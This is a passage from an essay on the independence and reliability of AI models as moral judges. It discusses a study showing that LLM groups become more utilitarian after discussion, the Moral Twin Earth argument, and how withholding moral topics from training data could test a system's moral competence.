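AI systems on a panel could discuss a question before voting, as jurors do. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how discussion affects the verdicts of six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Each model first rated how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 7. Copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma in groups of two or three for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgment, and gave private ratings at the end.

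Discussion made the models more willing to harm one person to help several. The effect appeared in personal dilemmas, in which someone does the harm directly, such as by pushing a man to his death to save five others. In these dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings rose for all six models, although for GPT-4.1 they rose only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those in which someone flips a switch.

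Groups of people shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. An earlier study found that people in groups pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that some of their models became less sensitive to moral rules, while others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

Whether the shift is an improvement depends on a disputed moral theory. A utilitarian might think the discussion corrected the models' first answers. But the discussion is a problem either way for someone who wants separate evidence from each judge, because it pushes them all in the same direction. If five models begin with mixed views about the man on the footbridge and agree after talking, some of their agreement comes from the conversation. Each group in the experiment consisted of copies of one model, so a mixed group might behave differently.

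Discussion can still be useful, because one system may raise a fact or an objection that the others missed. To preserve the separate verdicts, a panel can record every judge's answer and reasons before any judge sees another's. A user can then compare the verdicts from before and after the discussion and read any argument that changed a judge's verdict.

### Independence and competence

All these changes leave human moral writing as a common source. People would have less reason to trust the moral judgment of a system that had never read any, and might not know what its answers meant. This would limit the value of its agreement with today's models, even though it couldn't have picked up a prejudice from that writing.

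Suppose engineers train a system on mathematics, physics and biology, with every moral word removed. To ask it whether the nurse's lie was wrong, they first have to teach it what "wrong" means. If they use examples of wrong acts, they bring back the human judgments they were trying to keep out. If they don't, its answer may be about something else, such as whether the lie was unusual or inefficient, so it could call the lie wrong without agreeing with anyone about morality.

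In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described an imaginary "Moral Twin Earth" whose inhabitants use moral words to guide and criticise conduct, as people do here, but apply them by a different theory. Horgan and Timmons argued that the two peoples would be disagreeing about what is right, not merely using one word for two things. If they are right, a system could mean "wrong" by some word without classifying acts as people do, as long as the word played the same role in what the system refuses to do, objects to and holds others responsible for. Engineers could look for that role without supplying a list of wrong acts, though it is hard to say how closely it would have to match.

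An independent judge can be worth asking even if its judgment is quite poor. In the earlier example of ten judges who copy a common source half the time, their agreement gave odds of 12.5 to 1. If an independent judge who is right only 60 per cent of the time also agreed, the odds would rise to about 19 to 1.

But the user has to know that the judge is better than chance. If its accuracy is equally likely to be 60 or 40 per cent, it is right half the time on average, and its agreement leaves the odds unchanged at 12.5 to 1. Dawid and Skene's method has the same problem, because the votes fit equally well whether a judge is usually right or usually wrong. This might well apply to a system with no human moral education, since nobody would have a reason to expect its verdicts to be right more often than chance.

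The best reply is that a judge only needs to be independent of the moral writing under suspicion. The four mathematicians who proved the four-colour theorem again in the 1990s kept the general plan and replaced the parts that readers couldn't check. Engineers could similarly teach a system with a short collection of cases about theft, cruelty and broken promises, and withhold everything people have written about assisted suicide. The cases would show the system how people use the word "wrong", and anyone could read them. If the system then judged assisted suicide, it couldn't be copying the usual opinion.

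Engineers could test such a system's competence by withholding a moral topic that people have already settled. They could remove all writing about slavery from its training data, keep the cases about theft and cruelty, and then ask whether one person may own another. A system that says no has worked out an answer that many past writers got wrong. If it also gave the accepted answer on nine other withheld topics, guessing would be a poor explanation, because the chance of guessing ten yes-or-no answers correctly is 1 in 1,024. These results would be much better evidence of its competence on disputed questions than success on cases in its training data.

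The plan has practical problems. Levine and colleagues couldn't remove every trace of the years after 1930, and moral opinions are harder to filter out than dates because they appear throughout novels, laws and news reports. A system also needs a great deal of text to become capable at all. The test loses its value if engineers keep changing the system until it condemns slavery, since they would be training it on the answer.

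Success would also show only that the system can extend moral views people already accept. In 1800, many people choosing examples of theft might have included a slave who "stole" himself from his owner by running away. A system taught with that example could reason well and still defend slavery. People choosing examples today may unknowingly be making a similar mistake, and every system that learns from their collection would share it. Engineers could reduce this risk by having people from very different moral traditions write separate collections and training one system on each. If the systems agreed, their agreement would be less likely to come from one group's mistake, but a mistake that all the groups make would remain in every collection.
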